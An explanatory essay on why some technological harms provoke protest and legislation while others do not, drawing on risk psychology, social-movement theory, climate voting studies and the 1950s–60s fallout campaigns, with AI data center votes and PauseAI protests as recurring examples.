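# How the tangibility, timing and observability of harms shape political responses to new technologies

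## How a harm becomes a political demand

Some new technologies provoke mass protest and quick legislation, while others with equal or larger risks go years with little of either. Part of the difference may depend on whether people can picture the harm, when it arrives, whether anyone can detect it, and whether the public can trace it to somebody. Social scientists disagree about how much these features matter, since protest and legislation also depend on money and organisation.

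Different harms from the same technology can draw uneven political responses, as with artificial intelligence (AI). In November 2026 data centers, which house the computers that run AI, lost 40 of 41 local ballot votes in the United States (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Less than three weeks later PauseAI, which campaigns to halt work on the most advanced AI systems and warns that they could cause human extinction, held what it called its largest rally yet, in London. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) put the crowd at around 1,000, while *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported only "hundreds".

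Marching takes an afternoon rather than the few minutes needed to vote, and a local ballot can decide what gets built in a town but hardly how capable an AI system may become. Even with these differences, the contrast looks odd, because catastrophic AI risk (the risk that advanced AI causes harm on the scale of a society or of humanity) includes extinction, which would be incomparably worse than a higher electricity bill.

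### From injury to grievance

A harm goes through several steps before it leads to a law. The harm occurs, and someone notices it. People blame it on a company, an agency or a technology. Those who feel wronged discover that others feel the same, so that a private complaint becomes a shared grievance, and somebody organises them. Mobilisation is the move from private concern to collective political action, such as protest, petitions, lawsuits, lobbying or voting on the issue. The problem then reaches the agenda, the short list of matters that officials are paying serious attention to, and lawmakers adopt a policy. Real cases skip or repeat steps, but the sequence is useful for finding where the response to a given harm stalled.

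Much of the thinking about the early steps comes from the sociology of law. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes what happens to injuries before any lawyer hears of them. It gives the hypothetical example of a population living downwind of a nuclear test site, where radiation has given some people cancer and some of them do not know they are sick. They must first learn that something has injured them, which the paper calls naming. Blaming comes next, when a person attributes the injury to the fault of someone else. In claiming, the person takes the grievance to whoever seems responsible and asks for a remedy. If the other side refuses or stalls, the claim becomes a dispute.

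People can feel a symptom without naming it as a harm. Shipyard workers who installed insulation used to take it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. Asbestosis, the lung disease that asbestos causes, became an acknowledged illness and a ground for compensation only when the workers stopped regarding breathlessness as normal.

Blaming is also narrower than complaining. A person with a grievance feels wronged and believes that somebody could do something about it, even if a response is unlikely, so a complaint about the weather, or perhaps about inflation, does not count. People who blame themselves for an injury are less likely to voice a grievance. Felstiner and colleagues held that only a small fraction of injuries become disputes and that most drop out early. They suspected that naming might matter more than any later step, but acknowledged that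 this is hard to test, because asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may change whether the workers think of themselves as ill.

Their account is mostly about individuals, but it also describes how one person's complaint can become many people's cause. A woman in Chicago whom the police had strip-searched during a routine traffic stop sued and won damages. Her lawsuit turned a general complaint about police practice into a private case, but after she described her victory on television, hundreds of women telephoned the station with similar stories. Whether a grievance spreads in this way depends partly on whether a person's friends know one another. A collective response is much more likely when they all do than when they are strangers.

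Warnings about the future fit this scheme badly, because naming depends on an injury that someone has already experienced. A campaigner warning of human extinction from AI can still blame a company and demand a remedy from it, but has to establish the harm by argument, whereas the shipyard workers could point to their own lung disease.

### From grievance to law

The usual starting point for the later steps is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon. In the summary by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, Kingdon described policymaking as three separate streams. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as problems needing attention. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists have worked out, often over years and often with no particular crisis in mind. The politics stream includes the public mood,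 elections and interest-group pressure. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, an available solution and a favourable political mood coincide, and someone who wants change can join them.

Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) concluded that attention tends to shift to another subject before anyone can design a solution from scratch, so the solution may have to exist before the policy window opens. They also concluded that most windows close before anyone uses them. Reaching the agenda is therefore not enough for success, which Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines as officials selecting one idea from among its competitors and formally adopting it.

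A focusing event is a sudden, harmful and widely noticed event that pushes an issue on to the agenda, and it can create an opportunity for policy change. Two related terms describe less damaging events. A near miss could have caused serious harm but did not. In debates about AI, a warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come.

Kingdon's scheme suggests that data centers and extinction risk draw different political responses partly because a solution is more readily available for data centers, regardless of how visible each harm is. A town that dislikes a data center can restrict construction. At its London march in February, PauseAI (2026) demanded that the heads of AI companies publicly support a pause, as a first step towards binding international regulation. Even a government that fully agreed with these demands could not meet them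 by itself.

### Five properties of a harm

Writers on risk often call a harm "visible" or "invisible", which treats at least five different properties as one. The table defines each property and gives an imagined or simplified example of a harm that has it but lacks the other four.

| Property | Meaning | A harm with this property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tangibility | People can picture the harm in concrete terms, with victims, places or costs they recognise | A rise in cancer across a whole country, too slight for the statistics to show, decades after exposure to a pollutant that nobody suspects |
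| Observability | People outside the organisation that causes the harm can easily detect it, by the senses or by measurement | A slow change in the chemistry of seawater: any chemist with a meter can find it, but most people cannot picture what it does, blame nobody for it and bear only a sliver of the cost |
| Early timing | Latency, the time between exposure to a hazard and the appearance of the harm, is short | Pricing software that adds a hidden fraction of a cent to every purchase in the country from the day it goes live |
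| Attribution | The public traces the harm to a technology and to those responsible for it, rightly or wrongly | Loss of privacy to a few famous companies: people know whom they blame, but not what the companies do with the data or what will come of it, years from now, for millions of users |
| Concentration | The harm falls heavily on a few identifiable people; a diffuse harm spreads thinly over many | An obscure metabolic disorder, twenty years on, in the forty workers who handled a new solvent; no doctor tests for it and nobody connects it with the job |

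People most often confuse tangibility with observability. Tangibility depends on imagination, so a harm can be tangible before it happens, or even if it never does, whereas observability requires something to detect. Attribution depends on what the public believes. A community that blames the wrong factory for its illnesses has still attributed the harm in the sense that matters for politics, and it may well get the factory closed.

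Few harms have only one of the five properties, so most of the examples are artificial. An explosion at a chemical plant has all five, which makes it hard to tell which of them prompted the political response. The properties also reinforce one another. Measuring a harm makes it easier to assign blame, and when a harm strikes forty people in one town, newspapers can photograph the victims.

### Concern and salience

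An opinion poll can show that a harm worries people without showing that they will act on that worry. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about an issue, while salience is how high they rank it among all the problems they care about. Pollsters measure concern with questions that name the issue, such as "How worried are you about AI?" To measure salience, they ask questions such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", which respondents answer by naming an issue themselves. Someone may sincerely tell a pollster that AI is frightening and still base their vote on rents and hospital waiting lists.

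Political actions also differ in how much effort they take. In September 2026, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, after news stories about AI agents hacking companies and warnings of human extinction, as Foot reported in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (2026). Two people had attended the campaign's first protest in 2023. Signing up takes more effort than answering a poll but much less than spending a Saturday at a protest in central London, and the November protest drew at most 1,000 people, a small fraction of the number who had signed up in September.

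A worry that gets little public attention can still influence a politician who expects it to grow. This is a central idea in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), in which the political scientist R. Douglas Arnold explains how members of the US Congress weigh their votes against their chances of re-election. Citizens who are uninformed about a policy have only potential preferences about it, and a prudent legislator estimates how likely these are to become real ones.

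Two sets of reading notes on the book, Wikisum's *Arnold* and *R. Douglas Arnold* (2010), list the same four conditions on which this depends:

- **Magnitude.** Citizens respond to the size of an effect, and especially to its relative size. Wikisum uses this to explain the fierce resistance to a seemingly modest gasoline tax of ten cents a gallon.
- **Timing.** Citizens notice a policy's early effects and tend not to understand the later ones.
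- **Proximity.** Effects that cluster in one place are easier to notice. People become aware of a recession when a neighbour loses a job.
- **An instigator.** Somebody articulate has to point the effect out, as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader did for unsafe products.

Politicians can try to keep these conditions from being met. To pass something unpopular, congressional leaders try to break the "traceable link" between the policy and its effect, for instance by putting a pay rise for themselves in a bill about something else. Companies have a similar interest in keeping harms hard to trace to them. Felstiner and colleagues suggested that those responsible for the radiation in their example might manipulate what the people downwind knew.

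Arnold wrote about the effects of government policies, so the argument needs some adjusting before it applies to technologies. An angry citizen can look up who in Congress voted for a tax increase, but when a company's product does the damage, the legislator's fault is a failure to act, which leaves much less of a record. With that adjustment, the four conditions fit the data center votes well. The costs appear on electricity bills, which households already watch, the buildings go up nearby, and there were instigators. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) links the results to a fight that Black environmental organisers had waged for years. Human extinction would be a harm of great magnitude, and many people warn about it, but it isn't specific to any one place, and its timing is disputed.

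### The rival view: organisation and money

Many sociologists of protest doubt the assumption made so far, that the harm, or the perception of it, drives the politics. In *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, McCarthy and Zald (1977) objected to the theories then dominant in the United States, which treated shared grievances as a precondition of any movement. They pointed to several studies that had found little or no relation between how deprived people were, or felt, and whether they rebelled or protested. They proposed to treat grievances as one component among others, and sometimes "a secondary component". They were willing to assume, for their purposes, that every society always has enough discontent to supply a movement with followers, provided the movement is effectively organised and has the resources of some established group behind it. For some purposes they went further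 and argued that organisers may define grievances, or even create them.

McCarthy and Zald start from a problem that the economist Mancur Olson posed in 1965. A movement that wins cleaner air wins it for everyone, including people who took no part, so each individual has a reason to let others do the work. A shared grievance does not remove this obstacle, so they looked at what does: money, labour, organisations that make it easier to take part, careers for activists, and outside supporters with nothing to gain themselves, such as the white northern liberals who joined the civil rights movement in the South.

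McCarthy and Zald's main illustration is Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The bill was already before Congress when the American Medical Association claimed that the elderly were not complaining about their medical care. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the national trade union federation, began organising the elderly in support of the bill only after that claim. The need alone had not produced a movement, but organisers might not have succeeded without it, and McCarthy and Zald conceded that the elderly no doubt did need money for care. They also called their theory partial, and built it mainly on American cases and left-wing organisations.

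Recent protest against AI gives some support to each side. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) describes a national day of action that the non-profit Irreplaceable organised on 20 October 2026. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded the group, which launched in August and within about two months had activists out in 50 cities and on college campuses. One would expect such speed if existing organisations supply the means to protest. Yet only about two dozen people turned up outside the office of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and one of their placards was about water for data centers. A single weekday rally is weak evidence, but it suggests that organisers can arrange protests before many people are willing to join them.

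The two accounts overlap more than their emphases suggest. Arnold's instigator is in effect a resource. A concentrated harm also makes organising easier, because the victims have large stakes and often know one another already, and McCarthy and Zald expected closely connected populations to form more organisations. So when neighbours defeat a data center, both accounts can explain it equally well. Better evidence comes from cases where everyone can see a harm but nobody organises against it, or where a mass movement opposes something that has not yet hurt anyone.

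## Tangibility: concrete harms against described ones

Someone whose street has flooded may behave quite differently from someone who has read the flood statistics, even if both know the same facts about the risk. Psychologists have offered several explanations, most of which give some reason to expect that a harm people can picture will cause more political trouble than one they only hear described. The evidence for these explanations is uneven, and one of the best-known findings did badly when other researchers repeated the study.

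### What comes easily to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, the availability heuristic, usually works because common events are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when an example is memorable for some other reason, such as drama or fame.

In their most famous test, they asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, presumably because words that begin with a given letter are easier to think of than words that have it third. According to FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, a 2016 repeat with about 2,900 participants got the same result.

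The result is better supported than the explanation. Most consonants are more common at the start of a word, but Tversky and Kahneman chose five of the exceptions. Someone who applied the general rule to those five would have made the same mistakes without trying to recall any words.

In another of their experiments, which is harder to explain away, people listened to a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Of the 99 who then judged which sex had more names, 80 wrongly picked the sex with the famous names. Other listeners, who tried to write down the names from memory, recalled about 12 of the 19 famous ones and 8 of the 20 others.

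In studies described in *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, estimated the deaths from 41 causes. They thought homicide killed about as many people as strokes, when strokes killed about 11 times as many. Two American newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Participants' estimates followed the coverage closely even after allowing for the true death rates. But Slovic and colleagues pointed out that editors may also print what their readers already care about.

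People are also poor at noticing what is missing from a list. In another experiment, students estimated how many of 100 cases of a car failing to start were due to each cause in a diagram. With all six main causes shown, they assigned about 8 cases to "all other problems". With three of the causes removed, that figure should have risen to about 47, but it only doubled. Professional mechanics did little better. This suggests that a debate about a technology's familiar dangers can leave people thinking they have heard about most of its dangers.

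A harm can seem likely even if it has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people judge an unprecedented event by trying to construct a story that leads to it, and consider it likely if a convincing story comes easily. They thought a vivid film about an accidental nuclear war would make such a war seem more probable, but they expected readers to recognise this effect and did not test it. Such stories may still need to build on real memories. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the 1983 television film *The Day After* could draw on images of Hiroshima, while an AI takeover resembles nothing anyone has lived through.

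### One victim or many

In 1987 a small child known as "Baby Jessica" fell down a well in Texas, and the public sent more than $700,000 for her. People give more to help one particular person than to help many people they know only as a statistic, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested whether people donate more after reading about one victim than after reading statistics. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for donations to relieve hunger in Africa. Some letters had a photograph and short description of one little girl, and others gave statistics. People who read about the girl gave an average of $2.83, while those who read the statistics gave $1.17.

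Half of the participants had first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to numbers. In that half, donations for the girl dropped to $1.36, while donations in response to the statistics hardly changed, at $1.26. So even in the original study, a short explanation could remove most of the advantage of showing an individual victim. The participants who saw the girl also did not report significantly stronger feelings, which is a problem for the theory that sympathy explains the extra money.

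Later studies make the effect look weaker still. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people, and FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* lists the outcome as a failure. Identifying the victim explained essentially none of the variation in giving. The donations were hypothetical, so this was not an exact replication. But Lee and Feeley (2016) pooled 41 results from 22 experiments and found a correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and people's willingness to help. In the largest experiment, with 12,802 participants, it was 0.004. When Maier and colleagues reanalysed the pooled results to allow for successful experiments being published more often than failed ones, the average correlation fell to 0.002.

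Named victims still matter in politics because they can sue, testify before a committee or appear on television, as the woman in Chicago did after the police had strip-searched her. Their influence then depends on what they do and who hears about it, and an experiment with a charity letter tests neither. The replications do undermine the claim that one identified victim automatically moves people more than a large number does.

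### Near and far

Another explanation is psychological distance. In *Construal-Level Theory of Psychological Distance*, Trope and Liberman (2010) counted an event as distant if it is far off in time or space, happens to people unlike oneself, or may never happen. They argued that people think about distant events more abstractly. In an experiment by Fujita and colleagues (2006), students at New York University watched a video of two students talking. Those who believed the conversation had taken place at the university's campus in Florence described it in more abstract language than those who believed it had taken place in New York.

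The evidence that people neglect distant harms is poor. Spence, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2012), in *The Psychological Distance of Climate Change*, surveyed 1,822 people in Britain and found that those who saw climate change as closer were generally more concerned about it. But worry might just as well make a problem seem closer. Respondents who expected serious harm in developing countries were also more prepared to act, which is the opposite of what we would expect if distance simply made people indifferent.

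*The Psychological Distance of Climate Change Is Overestimated* (Van Valkengoed, Steg and Perlaviciute, 2023) reviews later work and concludes that most people already see climate change as happening here and now, and that experiments designed to make it feel closer have rarely led people to do more about it.

### Rare disasters and ordinary experience

The mechanism with the clearest mathematics concerns how people weigh rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students a series of gambles. In one, they chose between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Half of the students read these odds. The other half could press each of two unlabelled on-screen buttons as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted. Only 36% of those who read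 the odds took the risky option, compared with 72% of those who pressed the buttons.

Much of the gap comes from small samples. The typical student pressed the buttons only 15 times, or about seven times per button. With seven presses, about 48% of students (0.9^7) would never see a loss that occurs 10% of the time, and so would not know it existed. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) analysed more than 70,000 choices from experiments of this type. They confirmed that small samples were the largest cause, but a gap remained even when people had seen a representative set of outcomes.

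Real disasters are often much rarer than one in ten. Suppose that a town has a 1% chance of a disastrous flood each year, and that the years are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no such flood in 20 years is

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

or about 82%. Most people who judge by their own 20 years will conclude that the town doesn't flood. It takes about 69 years before the chance of having seen at least one flood reaches a half. The unlucky minority will be wrong in the other direction, since one flood in 20 years looks like an annual risk of 5%, five times the true figure.

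This means that at any given time, about four in five towns that flood separately have no recent experience of disaster. For a single disaster that would hit a whole country, the same 82% is the chance that nobody has recent experience, in which case there would be no neighbouring town to learn from.

People seem to judge risks by their own experience. Slovic and colleagues observed that bad drivers take trip after trip without an accident as proof of their skill, and that sales of earthquake insurance jump after an earthquake, then decline as memories fade. Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Global Warming*, applied the same reasoning to the climate. Scientists learn about warming from long statistical records, while most other people learn about it from the weather, where extreme events are too rare to cause much alarm. Weber argued that worry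 leads people to act, and that statistics produce little worry.

In the button experiment, however, description made people more cautious about a rare loss than experience did. A described danger may influence people less than one they have just suffered, but more than one they have lived near for years without incident. Advocates of a new technology can point to such a record without incidents, and it may take a description of the danger to counter it.

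### Dread without deaths

People can worry about a technology even when they have experienced little harm from it. In surveys of Americans from the 1970s, summarised in *Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987), students and League of Women Voters members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while risk experts ranked it 20th. Both lay groups estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, so a mistaken death toll alone doesn't explain their ranking.

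Some of the difference came from the possibility of a disaster that would do far more harm than an average year. Participants also rated each hazard on qualities such as whether exposure was voluntary, whether those exposed could control it and whether the harm was immediate. Nuclear power was rated at or near the bad end on all of these. Experts and lay people gave broadly similar ratings, even though they disagreed about how much risk nuclear power posed.

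With a longer list of 81 hazards, Slovic found that most of the qualities clustered into two factors:

- **Dread** combines a lack of control, a feeling of dread, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits.
- **Unfamiliarity**, which Slovic called "unknown risk", covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

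People found microwave ovens unfamiliar but did not dread them much. They dreaded nuclear weapons but understood them fairly well, and nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity. Dread predicted political attitudes better than unfamiliarity did. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

Hazards score higher for unfamiliarity when they are hard to observe and slow to appear, which is a problem for any simple claim that invisible harms go unnoticed. A harm that nobody can see may provoke little reaction if nobody has heard of it, but great anxiety once people learn that it might be there. A harm can also be tangible without a high death toll. People could picture a reactor disaster in detail at a time when reactors had killed very few. The factors come from ratings averaged over many people, and they explain differences between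 hazards much better than differences in worry between individuals.

AI's place on this map is uncertain. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) describes AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived controllability, which would put it towards the nuclear end of both factors, but it takes that description from the older theory rather than measuring it. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) use Slovic's general method of rating scales, but to study how people weigh AI's risks against its benefits rather than how much they dread it. The second paper also compares the public with academic experts.

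A technology's benefits may strongly affect how risky it seems. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* notes that, across technologies, people consistently tend to regard the useful ones as safer. Electricity from a reactor works the same in the home as electricity from a coal plant, so households never saw a distinctively nuclear benefit, whereas someone who uses a chatbot every day does see a benefit from AI. Daily use also makes a technology familiar, so AI's novelty score may be falling even if its most serious risks are as poorly understood as before. "AI" also covers both spelling checkers and autonomous weapons, which probably belong at opposite ends of the dread scale.

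### Fires, floods and heat

Climate change allows a test outside the laboratory. Scientists described the harm for decades before many people felt it, and extreme weather then hit some places but not others nearby. If the theory is right about how much tangibility matters, people who have been through a fire or a flood should think and vote differently from otherwise similar people who have not.

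In *Wildfire Exposure Increases Pro-Environment Voting within Democratic but Not Republican Areas*, Hazlett and Mildenberger (2020) compared the timing of Californian wildfires with neighbourhood-level results of ballot measures on costly environmental policies. Support rose by 5 to 6 percentage points within 5 kilometres of a recent fire, but barely rose beyond 15 kilometres. An increase of that size could decide a close vote in a burnt town, but would have little effect across a whole state. If one voter in fifty lived that close to a fire, the statewide total would move by about a tenth of a percentage point.

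The increase was concentrated in areas that vote Democratic and was close to zero in strongly Republican ones. Republicans who lived beside a fire could presumably picture the harm as well as anyone, but they were probably less likely to attribute it to climate change. Voters who doubt that the climate is changing have no reason to respond to a fire by supporting climate policy. The data describe neighbourhoods rather than individuals, so they cannot confirm this explanation.

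Hot weather has a small effect on opinion about global warming. *Turning Personal Experience into Political Attitudes* (Egan and Mullin, 2012) matched Americans' survey answers to their local weather in the preceding week. For every three degrees Fahrenheit above normal, people became about one percentage point more likely to say that there was solid evidence of global warming. *Climate Change Experiences Raise Environmental Concerns and Promote Green Voting* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) found that hot and dry spells in Europe raised both environmental concern and the vote for Green parties. The effects were stronger in cooler regions than around the Mediterranean, and weaker in poorer regions.

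When a harm is concrete, voters may respond to the relief effort rather than to the underlying danger. After the river Elbe flooded in 2002, the German government sent generous aid. Bechtel and Hainmueller (2011), in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?*, estimated that the aid raised the governing party's share of the vote by 7 percentage points in the affected areas, and that about a quarter of this gain lasted until the next election, in 2005.

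*How Will Climate Change Shape Climate Opinion?* (Howe, Marlon, Mildenberger and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 73 papers on weather and climate opinion and found mixed evidence, with some support for a weak effect of local temperature and extreme weather on opinion. Many studies asked people whether they had experienced unusual weather. People who already believe in climate change may be more likely to say yes, which would make experience seem to affect opinion more than it does. Studies that use weather records avoid this problem, but they measure the weather in a district, not what happened to each household.

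### Private reactions and collective action

Nearly all of this research measures what individuals think or what they do alone, such as a student choosing a button or a passer-by putting two dollars in an envelope. Voting on a ballot measure comes closer to mobilisation, but Californians could vote for environmental policies after a fire only because somebody had already put those policies on the ballot. McCarthy and Zald thought the decisive obstacle to mobilisation was that each person can leave the protesting to others and still share in any gains, and none of the experiments includes this obstacle.

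An effect that is small in individuals might grow when neighbours talk to one another, or disappear if nobody organises a discussion. Boudet and colleagues (2020) studied these local discussions in *Event Attribution and Partisanship Shape Local Discussion of Climate Change after Extreme Weather*. In American communities that had been through extreme weather, how much people connected it with climate change depended on whether scientists had made the link and on which party the community favoured, so experiencing the same kind of disaster did not by itself unite people around a cause.

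## Observability: fallout and other harms that must be measured

Fallout is the radioactive debris that falls to earth after a nuclear explosion. People cannot see, smell or taste it except close to the blast, and any cancer it causes may take decades to appear. Yet in the 1950s and early 1960s it provoked mass petitions in Japan and marches in the United States, and was one reason for the first treaty to limit nuclear tests. Much of this political response depended on measurements by people outside the weapons programmes.

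### Castle Bravo and the radioactive tuna

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in the Castle Bravo test. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) puts its power at 15 megatons, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and two and a half times what the planners expected. Fallout fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese tuna boat, the Lucky Dragon, 14 miles outside the official danger area.

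The test was secret until the boat got home. Distillations' *Atomic Tuna* (2026) describes how gritty flakes fell on the deck for two hours, and how the 23 crewmen reached port two weeks later with burns and their hair falling out. In Osaka, the biophysicist Yasushi Nishiwaki ran a radiation meter over fish from the catch. An ordinary tuna would have registered 20 or 30 counts a minute, but some of these registered 2,000, and one registered 60,000.

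Lewis Strauss chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which was responsible for the tests. He insisted that the tests had affected no other fish. Anyone with a Geiger counter could check this claim, and Japanese inspectors kept finding radioactive tuna on other boats. By the end of June the authorities had destroyed more than 400,000 pounds of it. Shoppers stayed away from the fish markets.

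Housewives and fishmongers in Suginami, a district of Tokyo, began a petition against hydrogen bombs. It had 250,000 signatures within a month and 20 million by the end of 1955, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*, while the No More Hiroshima & Nagasaki Museum puts the total at more than 30 million. In Hiroshima Prefecture, which had about two million people, over 890,000 had signed by August 1954, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. The Suginami housewives had already been meeting for six months to read books and discuss social issues. Although the Union of Concerned Scientists describes the people collecting signatures as ordinary citizens with no organised movement behind them, these housewives had the kind of existing ties that McCarthy and Zald thought a movement needs.

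The harm was partly visible. The fishermen had burns, one of them died in September, and the United States had dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities only nine years earlier. The change in policy at the end of 1954 comes closer to isolating the effect of measurement. Under American pressure, Japan adopted a looser radiation standard for fish and told local governments to stop monitoring them. The market recovered, although the contamination continued, as the historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations. The petition still kept growing through 1955. Shoppers apparently avoided tuna only while new readings were coming in, but people who already opposed the tests stayed angry without them.

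Fallout visibly injured the Marshall Islanders and harmed them far more than it harmed any Japanese shopper, but their injuries did not persuade the United States to stop testing. In April 1954 they petitioned the United Nations to end testing in their islands. The United States called their suggestions "eminently reasonable" but defended the tests as serving peace and security, according to the National Security Archive. The islanders lived in a territory that the United States administered, but they could not vote in American elections.

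### Strontium-90 and the baby teeth

In the United States, where there were no burnt fishermen to photograph, concern centred on strontium-90, a radioactive substance that did not exist before nuclear explosions and takes about 28 years to lose half its radioactivity. An explosion pushes it high into the atmosphere, and rain and snow bring it down on pasture. Because it resembles calcium chemically, it passes from grass into cows' milk and then into children's bones, where its radiation can cause cancer. According to the Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for the public, about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

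The AEC had been measuring strontium-90 in people for years. *I gave my baby tooth to science* (Alvarez and Mangano, 2021) recounts how the AEC's secret Project Sunshine collected more than 1,500 human samples, many from dead children whose parents had not consented. In November 1954 an AEC official told an internal committee that strontium-90 in New York's milk had increased, but the agency kept its figures to itself, so parents could hardly react to them.

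In 1958 the US Public Health Service published measurements of fallout in the milk of five cities, and St Louis had the highest level. The Appendix's *Atomic Anxiety and the Tooth Fairy* (2014) notes that officials called this safe, since a lifetime of drinking such milk would give only about a quarter of the permitted exposure. Many physicists doubted that any safe threshold existed. The chemist Linus Pauling had already drafted a petition against nuclear testing with the physicist Edward Condon and the biologist Barry Commoner, both at Washington University in St Louis. By the time Pauling presented it to the United Nations in January 1958, 9,235 scientists had signed.

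That spring, Commoner and others founded the Committee for Nuclear Information. Women made up 93 of its 185 charter members, according to the Missouri Encyclopedia. The committee launched the Baby Tooth Survey in December, after the biochemist Herman Kalckar suggested the method in the journal *Nature*. The physician Louise Reiss directed the survey, and volunteers collected the teeth through schools, libraries and dentists. Each child who gave a tooth received a button reading "I Gave My Tooth to Science". Washington University in St. Louis' *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970* puts the total at almost 300,000 teeth, and Alvarez and Mangano put it at 320,000.

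Harold Rosenthal's laboratory at the university did much of the analysis. Rosenthal, in *Implications of Environmental Strontium 90 Accumulation in Teeth and Bone of Children*, explained why teeth are so useful. Bone slowly renews itself, but the crown of a tooth keeps the strontium-90 it absorbed while it was forming, around the time of birth. The amount is proportional to the amount in the diet:

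C_T = K × C_D

Here C_T is the concentration in the tooth crown, C_D is the concentration in milk, and K depends on the type of tooth. For the front baby teeth of bottle-fed children, K was 0.63. If the milk contained 10 picocuries of strontium-90 per gram of calcium, the tooth would contain about 6.3. (A picocurie is a quantity of radioactive material in which about two atoms decay each minute.)

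*Strontium-90 Absorption by Deciduous Teeth* (Reiss, 1961) reported the first results, from 20,439 teeth. Front teeth from bottle-fed children born in late 1951 contained 0.188 picocuries per gram of calcium, and those from children born in late 1954 contained 0.588, about three times as much. Rosenthal later found a peak of 10.6 in children born around the end of 1963, about 56 times Reiss's 1951 figure. Other accounts give increases of thirty-fold to a hundred-fold, probably because levels around 1950 were so close to zero that the ratio depends heavily on the starting point. Children lose these teeth at about seven, so nobody could have seen the peak in shed teeth until about 1970.

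The survey measured exposure but could not show that any child was ill. The organisers wanted to follow the donors' health for 10 to 15 years but never did, because they could not test single teeth accurately enough. The survey did give parents evidence that strontium-90 was in the bodies of local children, and some parents took this very personally. One parent wrote to ask about a doctor's advice that freezing milk would halve its strontium-90.

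### Protest, the missile crisis and the treaty

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in August 1961 and the others followed. On 1 November 1961, women across the United States held a one-day strike that grew into the group Women Strike for Peace. *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* (Robinson, 2021) gives the usual estimate of 50,000 women in 60 cities, but notes that the group's own historian could not verify it. One of the group's slogans was "Pure Milk Not Poison". A member told a congressional committee that mothers putting breakfast on the table saw strontium-90 along with the cereal and milk.

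Reiss's results came out the same month, too late to have prompted the strike, but milk readings had been public for three years. The women had other reasons to be afraid. East Germany had begun building the Berlin Wall in August, and two days before the strike the Soviet Union had tested the largest bomb ever exploded. Fallout gave them an immediate, domestic reason to oppose an arms race they already feared.

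In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war. Wittner's *Looking Back* describes how President Kennedy then used Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, as a private messenger to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Cousins co-chaired the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), a leading disarmament group. Talks on a test ban had stalled over how many inspections each side could make on the other's territory, and in April 1963 Cousins persuaded Khrushchev that the dispute was an honest misunderstanding. He also urged Kennedy to give a speech calling for peace, and Kennedy gave one in June. In August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

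Some of those involved gave protest much of the credit. Robinson cites Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who credited Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, rather than the arms controllers inside the government, with persuading the president. Commoner recalled that parents sent the Senate a flood of letters, and thought senators were impressed by how well informed the writers were, since they could spell "strontium 90" and explain why it was dangerous. Neither Commoner nor Robinson is a neutral source, however, because Commoner had organised the campaign and Robinson has worked with Women Strike for Peace.

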